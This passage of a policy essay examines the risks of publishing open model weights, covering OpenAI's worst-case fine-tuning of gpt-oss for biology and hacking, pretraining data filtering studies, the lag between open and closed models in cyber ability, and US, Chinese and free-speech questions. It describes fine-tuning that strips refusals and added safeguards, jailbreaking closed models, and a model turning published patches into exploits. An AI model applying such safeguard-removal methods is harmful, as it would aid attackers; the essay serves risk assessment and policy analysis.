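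The researchers compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" threshold in its voluntary safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model no longer refused | A slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
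| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |
| Hardest tasks | Still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models.

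This is a sensible way to assess open weights because it tests what an attacker could have. SB 1047 would have required something similar. But Wallace and colleagues probably didn't find the worst case. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their software tools were basic, and that they did not train the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An attacker might do better on all three. On the other hand, the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

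OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker could extract from the closed model by jailbreaking it. A real attacker would have had to get past o3's refusals on every request and might have lost their account. Someone running gpt-oss on a private server faces neither obstacle, so gpt-oss could be more dangerous than o3 even if the two score the same.

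The findings were also soon out of date. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had tested was well below the High level in hacking. A year later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks without human help. Published weights can also become more dangerous when someone writes better software to run them, and the developer cannot withdraw them. An assessment before publication therefore has to allow for tools that don't exist yet, whereas an assessment of a hosted model only has to hold until the next assessment.

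### Leaving the knowledge out

If attackers can undo whatever a developer adds after training, it might be better never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from the full collection and others from a filtered version.

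The filter first searched every document for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens and flagged those that contained two or more. More than 90 percent of documents passed without further review. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove, which added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection.

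The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests, but no better than chance on one format of the biology test. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

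In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The set they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, even though it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. Getting good material would be a real barrier for a lone novice but not for a state laboratory.

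Filtering also did not stop the models from using information they were given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question. A different safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the documents could read them without the model. That is true of bare facts, but a novice who needs help understanding a paper or working out why an experiment failed would still gain from a model that can explain it.

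Research in 2026 has strengthened the case for acting early in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. Their model had only one billion parameters, and they used ordinary medical literature as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering removed more of the target ability from larger models than from smaller ones. This would be very encouraging if it held for frontier models, but Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models.

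How much text a developer removes from the training data seems to matter. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics within one, or for tendencies such as rudeness. The paper leaves open whether filtering could limit hacking ability. That would be hard, because a model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to program, and people want open models that can program. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology, and a government worried about hacking would have to rely on something else.

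### How much time does restricting a closed model buy?

If open models soon match closed ones, restricting a closed model only delays attackers. CAISI found that the best open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued that month that the delay was already too short to matter.

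Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what they measure. Raschka counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first had an equal score for general ability to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

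The gap in hacking is wider. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

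The gap on the day of release matters more to defenders than the gap some weeks later, because attackers can use an open model as soon as they can download it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when the closed models with similar scores were four to five months old. The figure of six to seven months includes the time since GLM-5.3's release.

Suppose that on 1 January Dogwood finishes a model that can find flaws that no earlier model could, and gives it only to vetted defenders. They need a month to search their software, two months to confirm and repair the flaws, and another month to get the repairs onto users' machines, so they finish on 1 May.

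| Delay before an open model catches up | Attackers can download it | Defenders' position |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 6 March | Eight weeks too late |
| Three months | 1 April | One month too late |
| Four months | 1 May | Just in time |
| Six to seven months | 1 July to 1 August | Two to three months to spare |

The calculation assumes that attackers can't get the same help by stealing or jailbreaking Dogwood's own model, and that open developers keep their present pace. They might slow down if they depend on distilling closed models, since distilling requires access to the model. The calculation also assumes that test scores reflect real ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the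 true delay may be longer than most estimates suggest. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. That would lengthen the delay only if defenders were allowed to use those models.

Project Glasswing provides a rough check on these numbers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the project's partners in April, and Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3, released in August, as similarly strong at building complete attacks. By that account, defenders had a head start of a little over four months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in October, so by that measure the head start lasted at least six months.

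Defenders can also lose part of their advantage by publishing a fix before users receive it. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes for Firefox to work out how to exploit the flaws. It succeeded against all six versions they tried, at about $1,000 each, after they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The last month in the example above is therefore the most dangerous, and defenders can shorten that period by delivering updates faster.

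In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. After a wave of serious flaw disclosures in October, Lambert now doubts that "fine" is accurate, but still expects a difficult period of adjustment rather than a collapse. The October disclosures don't prove that open models caused more attacks, since defenders use the same tools to find flaws. Lambert's original evidence also doesn't show that an April release would have been harmless, because by August defenders had used Mythos for four months and had repaired some of the flaws an attacker would have found in April.

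A delay of a few months helps when defenders can use it to repair software. It helps much less against a biological weapon, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes longer. For such dangers, restricting closed models achieves little unless somebody also stops the open ones.

### Marginal risk, and what open models are good for

Open models have benefits that a restriction would sacrifice. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A company can adapt one to a special task, and no supplier can change it or take it away, a protection that foreign customers of Fable 5 lacked in June. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude models of similar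 ability. Low prices help attackers too, but they help far more people who are doing ordinary work.

Defenders of open release therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible with other models, search engines and textbooks. Amazon published Ergo's weights about four weeks after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, blocking it would have deprived American users of a useful model while attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. Judging releases this way avoids pointless bans, which is why OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than usual in its decision on gpt-oss.

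However, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. For example, a model might need 100 points on some scale to be able to guide a novice to a biological weapon, and the best open model might have 70. If regulators allow any release that adds no more than five points to the best existing model, six developers in turn can reach 100 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

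A combined rule would work better. Regulators could allow any release below a fixed level of danger if it adds little to the risk from models already available. Above that level, they would forbid publication even if a slightly weaker model was already available. But forbidding a model achieves almost nothing once an equally dangerous one is public, so regulators would have to stop the first release, which no single country can be sure of doing.

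### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration's review framework covers only closed-source frontier models, Axios reports, and explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The framework is voluntary, but it gives developers of closed models a procedure for showing officials their models in advance.

This puts the caution in the wrong place, because officials examine the models that a developer could still withdraw and let through those that nobody can. The administration could answer that open models trail closed ones, so reviewers will have seen every new danger in a closed model first. Reviewers would then have a warning but no way to act on it. CAISI tests open models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but it published its assessments after people had downloaded the models.

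An American review would also have had no authority over Z.ai or Moonshot, which are subject to China's rules. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for officials to accept the filing, so it works much like a licence. The assessments focus on forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights much more than on weapons or hacking. The measures cover services and exempt developers that offer none to the public in China, so publishing weights for foreigners to download does not clearly require a filing.

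In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

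The exemption for what is already public may not cover a new model when its developer first publishes the weights. If first publication requires the simplified licence, Chinese officials will be able to block the release of a frontier model's weights, which no American official clearly has the power to do. Strict use of that power could delay attackers' access to open models more than any US restriction. But China might instead grant every licence, since open models win its companies customers and influence abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the ministry announced the draft, so the proposal has not yet stopped frontier releases.

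### Is publishing weights free speech?

An American law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Opponents would cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued after the government, which treated encryption software as a controlled export, told him to get a licence first.

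In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the export licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict protections, including clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, and the export licensing rules lacked them.

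The court withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended in 2003 without another appeals ruling. Two later decisions carry more weight. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that even code only a machine can easily read may be speech, but let the government restrict a program that unlocked DVDs because the restriction targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

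The free-speech argument applies less well to model weights than to Snuffle's source code. The *Bernstein* majority relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. People don't write weights by hand and can't learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A court might still give weights some protection because researchers exchange and study them. But under the reasoning in *Corley*, a narrow ban on models that can break into power grids would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

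The legal question is harder for biological risks. The DVD program worked without explaining anything to anyone, whereas a model that helps someone grow a virus does so by answering questions in plain English. A challenger could argue that the government was suppressing information because of its content, and courts judge such restrictions much more strictly. The government would reply that it was restricting a machine that tailors expert help to each user, and that all the published papers remained available. No court has decided between these positions.

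The procedural reasoning in *Bernstein* carries over best. If applied to publishing weights, a licensing law that let officials delay a decision indefinitely would be vulnerable to legal challenge, and so would a secret letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Published criteria, a firm deadline and a quick appeal would make the law fairer and easier to defend. SB 1047's ban would have avoided part of the problem because developers would not have needed permission to publish, but an injunction before release would have raised it again.

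Americans who want to download model weights may have a First Amendment right to receive them, even if the publisher is a Chinese company in Beijing that has no First Amendment rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it. An American ban on hosting or downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro would invite the same objection, and it would bind only people within reach of American courts.
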